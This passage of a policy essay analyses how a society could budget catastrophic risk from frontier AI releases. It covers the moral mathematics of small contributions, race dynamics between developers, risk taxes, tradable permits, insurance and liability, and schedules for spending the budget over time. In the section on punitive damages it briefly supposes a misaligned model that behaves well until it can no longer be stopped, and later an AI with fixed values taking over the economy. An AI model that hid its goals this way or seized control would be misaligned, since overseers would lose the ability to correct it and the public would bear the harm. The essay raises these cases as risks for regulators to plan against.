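The second premise therefore works best for a narrow kind of misuse, in which attackers need one particular ability and can already get it easily elsewhere. Companies' clauses are much broader. OpenAI's covers every category of danger it tracks, including AI that improves itself.

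### Whether a small addition is acceptable

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each eat one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. They later feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody would notice the loss of a single bean, so no bandit noticeably harms anyone, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover held that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, which is still one lunch.

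Derek Parfit discussed such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a chapter on five mistakes in moral mathematics. One mistake is to ignore small chances. If a nuclear engineer ignored every one-in-a-million chance that a part would cause a catastrophe on a given day, a catastrophe would happen fairly soon, because there are many parts, reactors and days.

This is the mistake most relevant to a risk budget. A release with a 5 in a million chance of killing a million people has an expected toll of five deaths. Few people would say that an action certain to kill five people is too small to matter. For 200 such releases, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths.

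Another mistake is to consider only the effects of single acts. Parfit imagined two people who shoot someone at the same moment, when either shot would have been fatal. Neither shooter changes whether the victim dies, but together they kill the victim. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if that act alone harms nobody. Releasing a model that is interchangeable with other developers' models could be wrong for the same reason.

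But the first mistake Parfit identified supports part of the replaceability argument. Suppose four people can save a hundred trapped miners, and a fifth is ready to replace any of them who leaves. One of the four could leave and save ten other people alone. If she credits each rescuer with a quarter of the lives saved, she will stay, because 25 is more than ten. Parfit thought this was wrong, because if she left, the miners would still be saved and so would the ten others. A developer deciding what to do should likewise ask what will happen if it holds back. The regulator still needs to assign each developer a share of the risk, for example with the Shapley value, to keep track of the budget.

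Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) gives a different defence of attention to consequences. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever customers have bought 25. Most purchases have no effect, but each has a one-in-25 chance of triggering an order of 25, so on average a purchase causes the butcher to order one chicken. Kagan argues that cases like Glover's must have the same structure, because if many small acts together make a noticeable difference, at least one of them must make a noticeable difference when it is added.

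Julia Nefsky disputed this in a reply published the same year, arguing that hunger and pain are vague, so someone can go from comfort to misery through a long series of steps, none of them noticeable. Her objection matters for the gradual catastrophes that Kasirzadeh describes, in which each model might weaken trust or resilience by an amount nobody could detect. It matters less for a budget of probabilities, because a chance of 5 in a million adds to the risk even though nobody can feel it.

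Kagan's approach also gives little reason to object when a model's expected effect really is zero, as it might be if an equivalent were already public. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky argued that an act can help to bring about an outcome even if it makes no difference, provided the outcome is not yet settled and could fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. On that view, a developer's restraint matters while the industry might still keep a dangerous capability out of public hands, but matters much less once thousands of people have downloaded the weights.

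The third premise therefore does not hold as a general rule. Whether a small addition to the risk is acceptable depends on how many others will make one. For instance, whether the running example's limit of 5 in a million per release is low enough depends on the number of releases.

### A race to the bottom or a gradual rise

When companies measure themselves against each other, the least responsible one can set the standard for all. Suppose five models each receive 100 attempts at misuse, and each developer's safeguards stop 99 of them, so five attempts get through in total. If one developer weakens its safeguards so that they stop only 90, the total rises to 14. The other four could then weaken theirs to stop 91 each and still be more protective than the first, but the total would rise to 46. The four followers would have added 32 successful attempts, compared with nine added by the first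 developer.

OpenAI's clause should prevent this because it requires that the overall risk not meaningfully increase, but OpenAI itself judges whether that requirement is met. The answer also depends on which models attackers choose. If all of them moved to the weakest model, 50 attempts would get through as soon as the first developer weakened its safeguards, and no more would get through when the others did the same.

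Standards can also slip without a defector. Suppose each developer in the running example lets every new model be 5% riskier than its last, which seems too little to matter. If the first release carries a risk of 5 in a million, the fortieth carries about 34 in a million, and the five developers' total risk for the decade is about 0.3%, three times the budget. Williams and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of such "risk creep".

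A fixed baseline would prevent much of this, and Anthropic already uses one for some dangers. Version 2.2 compared how far a novice could get towards a biological or chemical weapon using Anthropic's model with how far they could get using the online resources of 2023. A model that only matched its rivals would still show an increase over the 2023 baseline.

Companies have some reasons of their own not to weaken their safeguards. Customers and recruits may value a reputation for safety. Williams and colleagues add that a company that recognises a risk, protects against it and later weakens the protection would struggle to convince a court that the harm was unforeseeable. But companies also have to weigh these reasons against the cost of safeguards. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%.

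### The case for taking rivals into account

If a careful developer stops alone, its users may move to careless ones. Suppose its models carry a risk of 10 in a million a year, and the same amount of use would carry a risk of 30 in a million on its rivals' models. If the developer withdraws and half of its users move to those rivals, this removes a risk of 10 in a million but adds one of 15 in a million. In this example, withdrawing reduces the total risk only if fewer than a third of the users move.

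Anthropic also argues that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and that responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Amodei adds that a successful company can raise other companies' standards. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is one chief executive's account, but competition could plausibly raise standards this way. Mowshowitz accepts that the effect is real but considers Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so copying them would not justify a faster race.

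The harm from stopping alone is a reason to keep releasing models that are safer than the alternatives, but not a reason to make them less safe. If the careful developer relaxed its safeguards until its risk rose to 30 in a million, staying in the market would be twice as dangerous as withdrawing and losing half its users to rivals. The two versions of the fourth step therefore conflict.

Pausing temporarily is also different from withdrawing. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei, its CEO, called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026)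 reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. These decisions suggest that a leading company can pause briefly on its own without falling too far behind, but they are weak evidence about what would happen if it stopped for two years.

Amodei thinks a full halt is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious about a deal, and to resume slowly if negotiations fail. They disagree partly about the first premise. Amodei treats rivals' progress mainly as a constraint, while Lifland thinks a pause might change it.

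Marginal risk is also easier to estimate than absolute risk, because some unknowns cancel out. Nobody knows how many people would try to use AI to build a biological weapon, and estimates might differ by a factor of ten. But if two models attract the same people and one helps them twice as often as the other, that model is twice as dangerous for this purpose, however many people there are. A developer can use such comparisons to decide which of two models to release or which safeguard to improve, but not to determine whether either model fits within a budget, because that depends on how many people would try.

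Finally, a safeguard that changes nothing wastes money that could reduce risk elsewhere. If a model can do no more than one that anybody can download, protecting its weights from theft achieves little. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice appears to let companies compare their models with open-weight ones when deciding on security, though it is less clear whether they may do so for other safeguards.

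### What a sound version would have to show

In a sound version of the argument, the developer would name a specific rival model and show that people can already use it, that its dangerous capabilities match those of the developer's own model, and that its safeguards are weaker. An outside evaluator with access to both models could check this. If the rival model did not exist yet, the developer would have to state how likely it was to appear and when, and count the risk its own model would add if the rival never appeared.

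The developer would then estimate total risk with and without its decision. The estimate would have to include attackers who would not have switched models, harm from using the models together, extra accidents among its own users and any effect on how fast its rivals move. It should use a fixed baseline, so that risk accepted as an exception one year is not built into the baseline the next.

A developer making this argument would also have to show that total risk would stay within the budget if every developer in the same position did the same. Protecting the weights of an outdated model less strictly might pass this test. Removing filters against biological weapons from a popular chatbot because a less popular one lacks them probably would not.

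A developer that has relaxed a safeguard should also restore it when the facts change, for example if the rival withdraws its model or improves its protection. The developer can do this within days for a closed model but can't after publishing weights, so the evidence for an open-weight release would have to be stronger.

Even if a developer proved all of this, it would show only that its own restraint would not reduce the risk. If the models together exceeded the budget, the regulator would have to restrict all of them at once.

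## Taxes, tradable permits and compulsory insurance

A developer pays for its own safeguards, but other people would suffer most of the harm if those safeguards failed. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and usually recommend making whoever causes it pay. A government could do this by taxing risk, by issuing a limited number of permits to create it, or by making developers insure against the damage.

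### A tax on risk

A tax equal to the harm an activity does to others is called a Pigouvian tax, after the economist Arthur Pigou. For a risk, that means the expected harm. Suppose a release has a 5 in a million chance of killing a million people, and the government values each life at $10 million, slightly less than US agencies do when they weigh safety rules. The tax would be

0.000005 × 1,000,000 × $10 million = $50 million

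If the true probability is ten times higher, the tax should have been $500 million, and if it is ten times lower, $5 million. If the same 5 in a million chance were of human extinction, the tax would be $400 billion, which would amount to a ban.

Such errors can change how much risk developers take. Suppose the five developers with different costs, from the comparison of ways to divide the budget, start with a combined risk of 2,000 units, each a one in a million chance of catastrophe over the decade. A tax equal to the harm is $10 million per unit, and each developer removes risk as long as removing the next unit costs less than the tax. This leaves 250 units, or a 0.025% chance of catastrophe. If the regulator's risk estimates are ten times too low, developers pay only $1 million for each true unit and leave 1,750 units, or 0.175%. If the estimates are ten times too high, developers remove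 all the risk, if necessary by releasing nothing.

A government could instead tax something other than risk. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) suggests a tax equal to an AI system's revenue multiplied by its degree of misalignment, from zero to one, so a completely misaligned system would earn its owner nothing. But measuring misalignment is no easier than measuring risk. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) discusses taxes on data centres' electricity and on the number of computing operations a company uses. Electricity and operations are easier to measure, but taxes on them, like a limit on computing power, would track danger poorly.

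Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, also consider leakage, in which the taxed activity moves elsewhere. Driving a factory abroad would at least give a country cleaner air, but a country that drove out an AI developer could still suffer a pandemic that the developer's model helped to start.

### Tradable permits

With permits, the government fixes the amount of risk and lets the market set the price. In the running example, it would issue 1,000 permits, each for one unit of risk, and block any release whose developer didn't have enough permits to cover it. The initial division of permits would affect who pays but not the total risk. With the same costs as before, permits would trade at about $4 million each.

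*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a related plan by Larsen and colleagues. Countries would cap their total production of robots and computing power, then sell permits that companies could trade. Inspectors can count robots and chips, but under a permit system for catastrophic risk, someone would have to certify how many units of risk each model release carries.

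The developer knows its model best but gains from a low risk estimate. An evaluator that the developer chooses and pays has a similar conflict of interest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed, and the banks selling those securities paid for the ratings. A public body could avoid this conflict by assigning evaluators and paying them from a levy on all developers, though their estimates would still be uncertain.

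Trading can raise the true total risk even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose developers A and B each hold 200 permits. The evaluators underestimate A's risk and overestimate B's, so each permit covers 1.5 units of true risk at A and 0.5 at B. Together they create 400 units, as intended. But a permit is worth more to A, because A can do more with it. If A buys all of B's permits, its 400 permits will cover 600 units of true risk.

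Trading will tend to move permits towards the developers whose risk is most underestimated, so the estimates must be unbiased for whoever ends up holding the permits. A regulator could require extra permits when an estimate is uncertain. Similarly, under some US schemes for trading water pollution, a factory may have to pay farmers to prevent two pounds of polluted runoff for each extra pound it discharges, because runoff is hard to measure.

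If one company bought all 1,000 permits, the official total would still be 0.1%, but it would depend entirely on the estimates for that company's models. The company could use all its permits on a single release with a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, or hold them unused to keep rivals out. Holding them unused would lower the risk of catastrophe but give the company a near monopoly on advanced AI. New Zealand limits how much of the quota for a fish stock one company can own, and an AI regulator could set a similar limit on permits.

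### A fixed price or a fixed total

A regulator that doesn't know what safeguards cost can't be sure how developers will respond to a tax. Suppose it sets a tax of $4 million per unit of risk, expecting this to halve the total from 2,000 units to 1,000, but safeguards turn out to cost twice as much as it assumed. Developers would then reduce the total only to 1,500 units. If the regulator had instead issued permits for 1,000 units, the total would stay at 1,000 and the price of a permit would rise to $8 million.

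In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when each approach does better. In the simplest case, the expected advantage of a tax over permits is

σ² × (c − b) ÷ 2c²

Here c is how quickly the cost of removing another unit rises as developers remove more, b is how quickly the harm from another unit rises as the total grows, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about costs. A tax is better if c is larger than b, and permits are better if b is larger. Newell and Pizer found in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* that a price on greenhouse gases would bring several times the net benefit of a fixed quantity. The usual explanation is that each extra tonne does about as much harm as the last.

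The table applies this to the example in which safeguards cost twice as much as expected. It shows how much worse each instrument does than a regulator who knew the true costs would.

| Instrument | Every unit does $4 million of harm | Harm per unit rises by $20,000 with each unit above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax of $4 million per unit | No loss | $1.8 billion |
| 1,000 permits | $1 billion | $0.3 billion |

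Weitzman's result favours permits over a tax when each added unit of risk does much more harm than the last. The AI risk budget is measured in probability, so if risks are independent, the 1,001st unit adds about as many expected deaths as the first, even though a catastrophe is far worse than an ordinary accident. Weitzman's result then favours a tax. The case for permits is stronger if models are more dangerous in combination, or if each failure leaves society less able to contain the next.

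*On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2002) argues that taxes are better than quantity limits even when harm rises steeply, because a government can set a rate that rises with the harm or change the rate after a mistake. A regulator might charge $4 million per unit up to 1,000 units and $20 million for each unit beyond that. Changing the rate later works less well for open-weight models, because a higher tax next year won't recall a model that is already public.

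Countries acting separately may also choose differently from a global regulator. In *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, Weitzman (2019) found that when pollution crosses borders, each government does best by applying the original rule to its own costs and benefits. Harm to one country's people rises less steeply than harm to the world, so a country that counts only its own harm may prefer a tax where a cap would be safer for the world.

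### Insurance for dangerous research

In 2012 scientists reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between mammals. Supporters said the work would help people prepare for a pandemic, while opponents feared it could start one. The US government commissioned a study that put numbers on the risks but described the benefits only in words.

*Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposed putting a monetary value on a research project's risk and adding it to the cost of the grant. Funders could then judge the science as they normally do, but against its full cost to society. Either a state body would estimate the risk and charge for it, much like a tax, or the laboratory would have to buy liability insurance.

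For the insurance to work, laboratories would have to be liable for accidents even if nobody could prove negligence. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped through badly maintained drains at Pirbright in England. Nobody could show that a specific party had been negligent, so governments, farmers and consumers bore the cost. Under the proposal, an insurer would pay, so it would have a financial reason to estimate the risk accurately and charge safer laboratories less.

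Farquhar and colleagues think insurance suits accidents better than deliberate misuse. If terrorists learned something from a published paper, a court would struggle to decide whether its authors were liable. The state charge avoids this problem because nobody has to prove afterwards who caused the harm. Much of the risk from AI also comes from misuse, so insurance alone would leave a large share of it uncovered.

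### The pool for American nuclear plants

Before 1957, insurers were unwilling to cover nuclear accidents, which could be enormous and were hard to model. The Price-Anderson Act required plant owners to buy as much cover as the market offered and limited their total liability. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all US reactors must share the excess, up to about $160 million per reactor, or roughly $15 billion in total. Congress would have to decide how to handle any costs beyond that.

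The insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, well within the limit. The Fukushima accident has cost well over $100 billion, several times what the American pool could pay. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that owners don't have to set their contributions aside in advance, so the whole industry carries a large uninsured risk.

The main benefit of insuring nuclear plants may be that insurers monitor them. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that insurers inspect plants, rate their safety and model possible accidents. In the 1970s, insurers expected about one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report expected one in every 20,000. The insurers' estimate proved roughly right. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that insurers could learn about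 AI more easily because testing a live model is much cheaper than testing a reactor.

An earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), proposed a similar system for frontier AI. Developers would be liable without proof of negligence, but only up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance. A limit of $15 billion would give them little direct financial reason to reduce the risk, because a fair premium for a one in a million chance of paying that much is $15,000, while the expected harm is $10 million. Any real improvement in safety would have to come mostly from conditions insurers attached to the policy.

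### What insurers will cover for AI

Until recently, many companies had "silent" cover for AI, meaning their ordinary policies neither mentioned nor excluded it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reported that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far, although exclusions were becoming more common.

AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked US state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard corporate policies, according to *The coverage gap*. WR Berkley's exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, and AIG had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers made similar requests. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that regulators approved more than 80% of the requests and exclusions began taking effect in January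 2026.

Other insurers saw an opportunity in AI cover, and Trout lists Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company among the start-ups competing to offer or price it. By May 2026, some AI threats were explicitly insured, some were silently covered and others were excluded, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared 55 classes of threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions.

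Frontier developers have a harder time getting insurance. Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough cover even for lawsuits over harms far smaller than a catastrophe. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it disclosed that its insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). It also warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

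### Harm larger than the company

A company is "judgment-proof" when a court could order it to pay more than it has. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing. If each life is valued at $10 million, a catastrophe that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm, 76 times the company's cash.

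This weakens the incentive to be careful before anything goes wrong. For a developer with $131 billion, a 5 in a million chance of losing everything is an expected loss of about $650,000, compared with expected harm of $50 million. If its shareholders would also lose a business worth a trillion dollars, the expected loss rises to about $5.7 million, about a ninth of the expected harm. The threat of a lawsuit adds no incentive to avoid human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue or collect.

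The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way round this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). If a smaller accident showed that a developer had risked a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for that risk. Suppose the release with an expected harm of $50 million also has a 1% chance of causing such an accident. Punitive damages of $5 billion, which the developer could afford, would then raise its expected payment to the full $50 million.

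The method depends on near misses being much more common than catastrophes. If this near miss had only a one in 10,000 chance of happening, the damages would have to be $500 billion, more than the developer has. Some catastrophes may come without any near miss, for example if a misaligned model behaved well until it could no longer be stopped. US courts also might not allow such large awards. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm, so an accident that did $10 million of damage would normally justify less than $100 million in punitive damages.

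Large penalties for near misses would also give developers a strong reason to hide them. For laboratories, Farquhar and colleagues recommended measures to weaken that incentive, such as forbidding insurers to raise premiums after an accident, so that others could learn from it. A court could perhaps reserve the heaviest damages for near misses that a developer failed to report promptly.

### Making rivals share the bill

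*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a catastrophe costs more than the responsible company can pay, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. The scheme is modelled on state funds that make insurers pay when another insurer fails. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from measures such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

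Friedman hopes developers would watch each other more closely, share safety tools and perhaps set up a joint insurer with its own safety standards. But a company might take more risk if its rivals will pay for the harm. Friedman's simplest answer is that rivals should pay nothing until the responsible company has run out of money, though a government might set a lower threshold to save a company whose collapse would be dangerous.

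If five developers had $131 billion each, together they could pay $655 billion. To show how large a disaster might be, Friedman uses Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $125 billion, and COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. One developer could just about pay for the hurricane without the others, but all five together could pay for only 4% of the pandemic. The scheme would therefore help most with disasters between those sizes.

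It also doesn't increase what the company that causes the disaster pays, because that company loses everything either way. Any extra caution has to come from pressure by rivals, who may not know what happens inside its laboratories. A formula based on size could also charge a large, careful developer more than a small, reckless one.

### Whether liability should follow fault

Amodei would make developers pay only for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and divide responsibility according to fault. In the November 2026 passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei adds that obeying safety laws should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that liability can't ensure safety without regulation.

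This is fairer to individual companies than Friedman's scheme, under which a careful developer could owe billions for a rival's mistake. It also rewards developers for taking precautions. But a budget also has to include risk that is nobody's fault. Even if every developer takes reasonable care, total risk can grow with each release without any developer owing anything for it. The lawyer Donald Hawthorne likewise questions whether negligence is an adequate test if reasonable care can't eliminate the danger from AI agents (Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*).

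The two approaches could be partly combined. A court could use Amodei's standard to decide whether a developer was liable, and Friedman's scheme could then cover any damages the developer couldn't pay. Rivals would still have to pay even if they had done nothing wrong.

The question is becoming more urgent in the United States, where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. But *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents establish whether developers or their customers should pay when an AI agent causes harm.

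### Which instruments can hold the total

The table shows the total risk over the decade under four of these arrangements for the same five developers. Without further safeguards, the total would be 0.2%. The last column assumes that everyone, including the developers, underestimates the risk by a factor of ten.

| Instrument | Costs and risks as expected | Safeguards cost twice as much | True risk is ten times the estimate |
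|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of $4 million per unit | 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.19% |
| Tax equal to the harm, $10 million per unit | 0.025% | 0.075% | 0.175% |
| 1,000 permits | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Liability up to $131 billion per developer | 0.197% | 0.198% | 0.2% |

Of these instruments, only permits can enforce a budget, because they hold total risk at 0.1% even when safeguards cost more than expected. Taxes and liability discourage risk, but developers can still take as much as they are willing to pay for. Permits do worst when risk estimates are ten times too low, because the industry then appears to need only 200 permits and the cap has no effect. A tax still removes some of the risk in that case. A regulator could combine permits with a tax by capping the number of permits and charging a minimum price for each.

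Compulsory insurance could stop some releases, because a developer that couldn't find an insurer could not release its model. But insurers look at how much they might have to pay, so with liability capped at $15 billion, they would treat a model that might kill a million people much like one that might kill a billion. They could also keep insuring new models after the society's risk budget had run out.

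Even a permit system needs a regulator that can block a release. In the EU's carbon market, a company that emits more than its permits cover must pay a fine of at least €100 per tonne and hand over the missing permits later. An AI developer could also give up future permits, but people would already have faced the extra risk, and they would continue to face it if the model were public.

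## Spending the budget over time

A regulator that can block releases still has to decide how much of the 0.1% budget developers may use each year. Dividing it evenly over the decade allows 0.01% a year. But AI will still exist after the decade ends, and even a small yearly risk that never falls makes a catastrophe certain in the long run.

### Schedules with a finite total

If the risk stays at 0.01% a year, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for n years is 0.9999^n, which approaches zero as n grows. The first catastrophe would come after 10,000 years on average, and a lower constant risk would only delay it.

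Suppose instead that the society allows 0.05% in the first year and halves the limit every year after that:

0.05% + 0.025% + 0.0125% + … = 0.1%

Each year's limit is half of the remaining budget, so the total never exceeds 0.1%. A limit that falls every year doesn't always cap the total, though. If the limit is 0.05% divided by the number of the year (0.05%, 0.025%, 0.017% and so on), the total grows without end, although very slowly.

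| Yearly limit | Risk over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 10,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% every year | 0.1% | 1.0% | 63% | Certain |
| 0.05% divided by the number of the year | 0.15% | 0.26% | 0.49% | Certain |
| 0.01%, falling by a tenth each year | 0.065% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.05%, halving each year | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Halving the annual limit each year is very demanding. With 20 releases a year, the limit per release would fall from 25 in a million in year one to about one in 20 million in year ten, while the models were presumably becoming more capable. Cutting the annual limit by a tenth each year is much gentler. It starts at the same 0.01% as the even division, but the budget would never run out, whereas the even division would use it up in ten years.

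The value of safety work also depends on whether it makes a single year safe or brings a lasting improvement. *High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper, argues that high existential risk makes reducing that risk less valuable, because a later disaster may undo the gain. If the risk is always 20% per century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries. Eliminating this century's risk raises that to five. At 1% per century, doing the same raises it from 99 to 100, so the gain is one century in both cases. Work that lowers the risk in every later century gains far more.

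### Lasting risk and one-time risk

The best schedule also depends on whether a danger lasts as long as some condition does or comes once, during a change. Gan applies this distinction, which comes from Bostrom, to AI. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) illustrates the one-time kind with a minefield, where running across twice as fast does not halve the danger. An asteroid strike is a lasting risk, because every year without a way to deflect asteroids adds the same small chance of a strike.

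Moving faster reduces a lasting risk if progress will end it, but it is usually better to prepare before taking a one-time risk. AI may involve both kinds of risk. Suppose that public models already create a risk of catastrophe every year, and a much stronger model would provide a defence that ends it. Releasing the stronger model today would carry a one-time risk of 0.16%, and every two years of safety research before release would halve that risk. The table shows the total risk for two levels of yearly risk from the public models.

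| Years of waiting | One-time risk | Total if public models add 0.005% a year | Total if they add 0.03% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16% | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.08% | 0.09% | 0.14% |
| 4 | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.16% |
| 7 | 0.014% | 0.049% | 0.22% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.055% | 0.31% |

The best time to release is when the lasting risk added by waiting slightly longer equals the one-time risk removed. That point comes after about seven years if the public models are fairly safe. If they are dangerous, it comes after about two years, and no schedule stays within the 0.1% budget.

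*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a similar comparison for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It estimates that a year's delay would cut AI risk by about 1% and add only 0.0001% of natural risk, such as from asteroids. Nuclear war and climate change add more, but not enough to outweigh the reduction in AI risk. The estimate for natural risk is based on a long geological record, but the 1% is a guess about how much a year of research achieves.

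### The case for spending early

If advanced AI would prevent a million deaths a year, delaying it by a year would mean a million more deaths. To save that many lives in expectation, the delay would have to cut the chance of human extinction by 0.0125 percentage points, or one in 8,000. But if the catastrophe would kill a million people, as in the running example, removing the whole 0.1% risk would save only 1,000 lives in expectation. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for extinction than for smaller catastrophes.

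Faster growth might also reduce the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give two reasons. A society that develops faster spends less time at each level of technology, including the dangerous ones. It also gets rich sooner, and richer people will give up more consumption for safety.

Suppose a society must pass through ten levels of technology, each with a 0.01% risk of catastrophe for every year spent there. The total risk is about 1% if each level takes ten years and about 0.5% if each takes five. But moving faster doesn't lower the total if the danger at each level comes only once, when people first try the new technology.

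The effect of wealth can be written as a formula for the hazard rate, which *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) quotes from Aschenbrenner and Trammell's earlier work:

hazard rate = constant × C^ε × H^(−β)

C is consumption, H is spending on safety, and ε and β measure how strongly each affects the hazard. Suppose both ε and β equal one, consumption grows by 2% a year and safety spending grows by 4%. The hazard then falls by 1.9% a year, and its total over all time is 52 times the first year's hazard. To keep that total within a 0.1% budget, the first year's hazard could be at most 0.0019%.

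In the original paper, Aschenbrenner described the present as a possible "time of perils", in which people have the means to destroy themselves but are not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. He also warned that a catastrophe may be unavoidable if growth adds a lot of danger and safety research quickly runs into diminishing returns. In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is usually positive and could easily be high.

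The 2024 argument is a good one against stopping all technological progress, but a weaker one for speeding up AI, because it concerns growth that speeds up every kind of technology equally, including safety. A race between AI companies could speed up capabilities more than safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* adds that advanced AI with fixed values might take over the economy before anyone realises that growth is raising the risk, and might then never pay for the necessary protection.

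Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should use an AI technology that raises growth but might kill everyone. It should stop when

growth rate ÷ yearly risk = value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption

Suppose AI gives 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, so the left side is 10. Jones starts the right side at 6, so the society goes ahead with AI. As people get richer, they have more to lose and another dollar matters less to them, so the right side rises. If a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, the right side reaches 10 after 40 years, and the society should stop then, having run a 33% risk of extinction. If a dollar is worth only a quarter as much to that person, the society should stop after about four and a half years, having run a risk of about 4%.

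Both totals are far above 0.1%, and the large gap between them comes from one assumption about the value of money. The model's more robust result is that a society should accept less risk as it gets richer, which supports a declining schedule. Jones also finds that people should accept more risk if AI would lengthen their lives as well as raise their incomes.

### The case for waiting

A risk budget allows more releases later if safety research makes each release less dangerous. If releasing a model today carries a 10 in a million risk of catastrophe, and the same release would carry a 2.5 in a million risk in two years, society could release four such models then for the same risk as one now.

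Waiting also lets a regulator learn how risky a model is. Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to be 10 or 190 in a million, and a year of testing would show which. Releasing it now uses 100 in a million of the risk budget on average. A regulator that waits, and approves the model only if its risk is 10 in a million, uses 5 in a million on average, because half the time it approves nothing. Society loses a year of the model's benefits, or all of them if the model proves to have the higher risk.

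Waiting is only useful if people can make use of the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so studying them revealed little about the dangers ahead. Today's models show many of the behaviours researchers need to understand. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

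The opposite concern is that a pause would also slow safety research, because that research depends on the newest models. This seems partly right, and is a reason to prefer rules that limit capabilities work while letting safety researchers keep their tools.

### Whether survived risk still counts

Suppose that after six years developers have used 0.06 percentage points of the 0.1% budget and no catastrophe has happened. One view is that 0.04 points are left. The other is that the society survived that risk and nobody can be harmed by it now, so the full 0.1% is available again.

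The probabilities are correct in both views. Using another 0.04% brings the total risk, as measured from the start of the decade, to 0.1%, and using another 0.1% brings it to 0.16%. But by year six the earlier years have passed without a catastrophe, so the chance of one in the remaining years is only 0.04% or 0.1%.

The argument for ignoring past risks is that two societies with the same prospects should make the same choices. If one took large risks five years ago and the other took none, it seems odd to let only the second have a useful model. But a society that restored its budget after every safe year would have no limit on its total risk, which is the same mistake as restoring a spacecraft's contamination allowance after each safe flight.

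The society has a reason to stop at 0.04% even if past risk is no longer dangerous, because it accepted 0.1% in return for ten years of benefits and only four of those years remain. A fresh 0.1% would mean accepting 0.025% a year instead of 0.01%, for benefits that are no larger. If the benefits have grown, the society can decide to accept more risk. Surviving so far is not a reason to do so, because a society with a 0.06% risk of catastrophe would almost certainly have survived.

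Some of the used budget may also cover risk that is still to come. If the regulator counted the future risk of public models against the budget when they were released, perhaps 0.02% of the 0.06% covers years that have not happened yet. Even someone who ignores past risk has to count that part.

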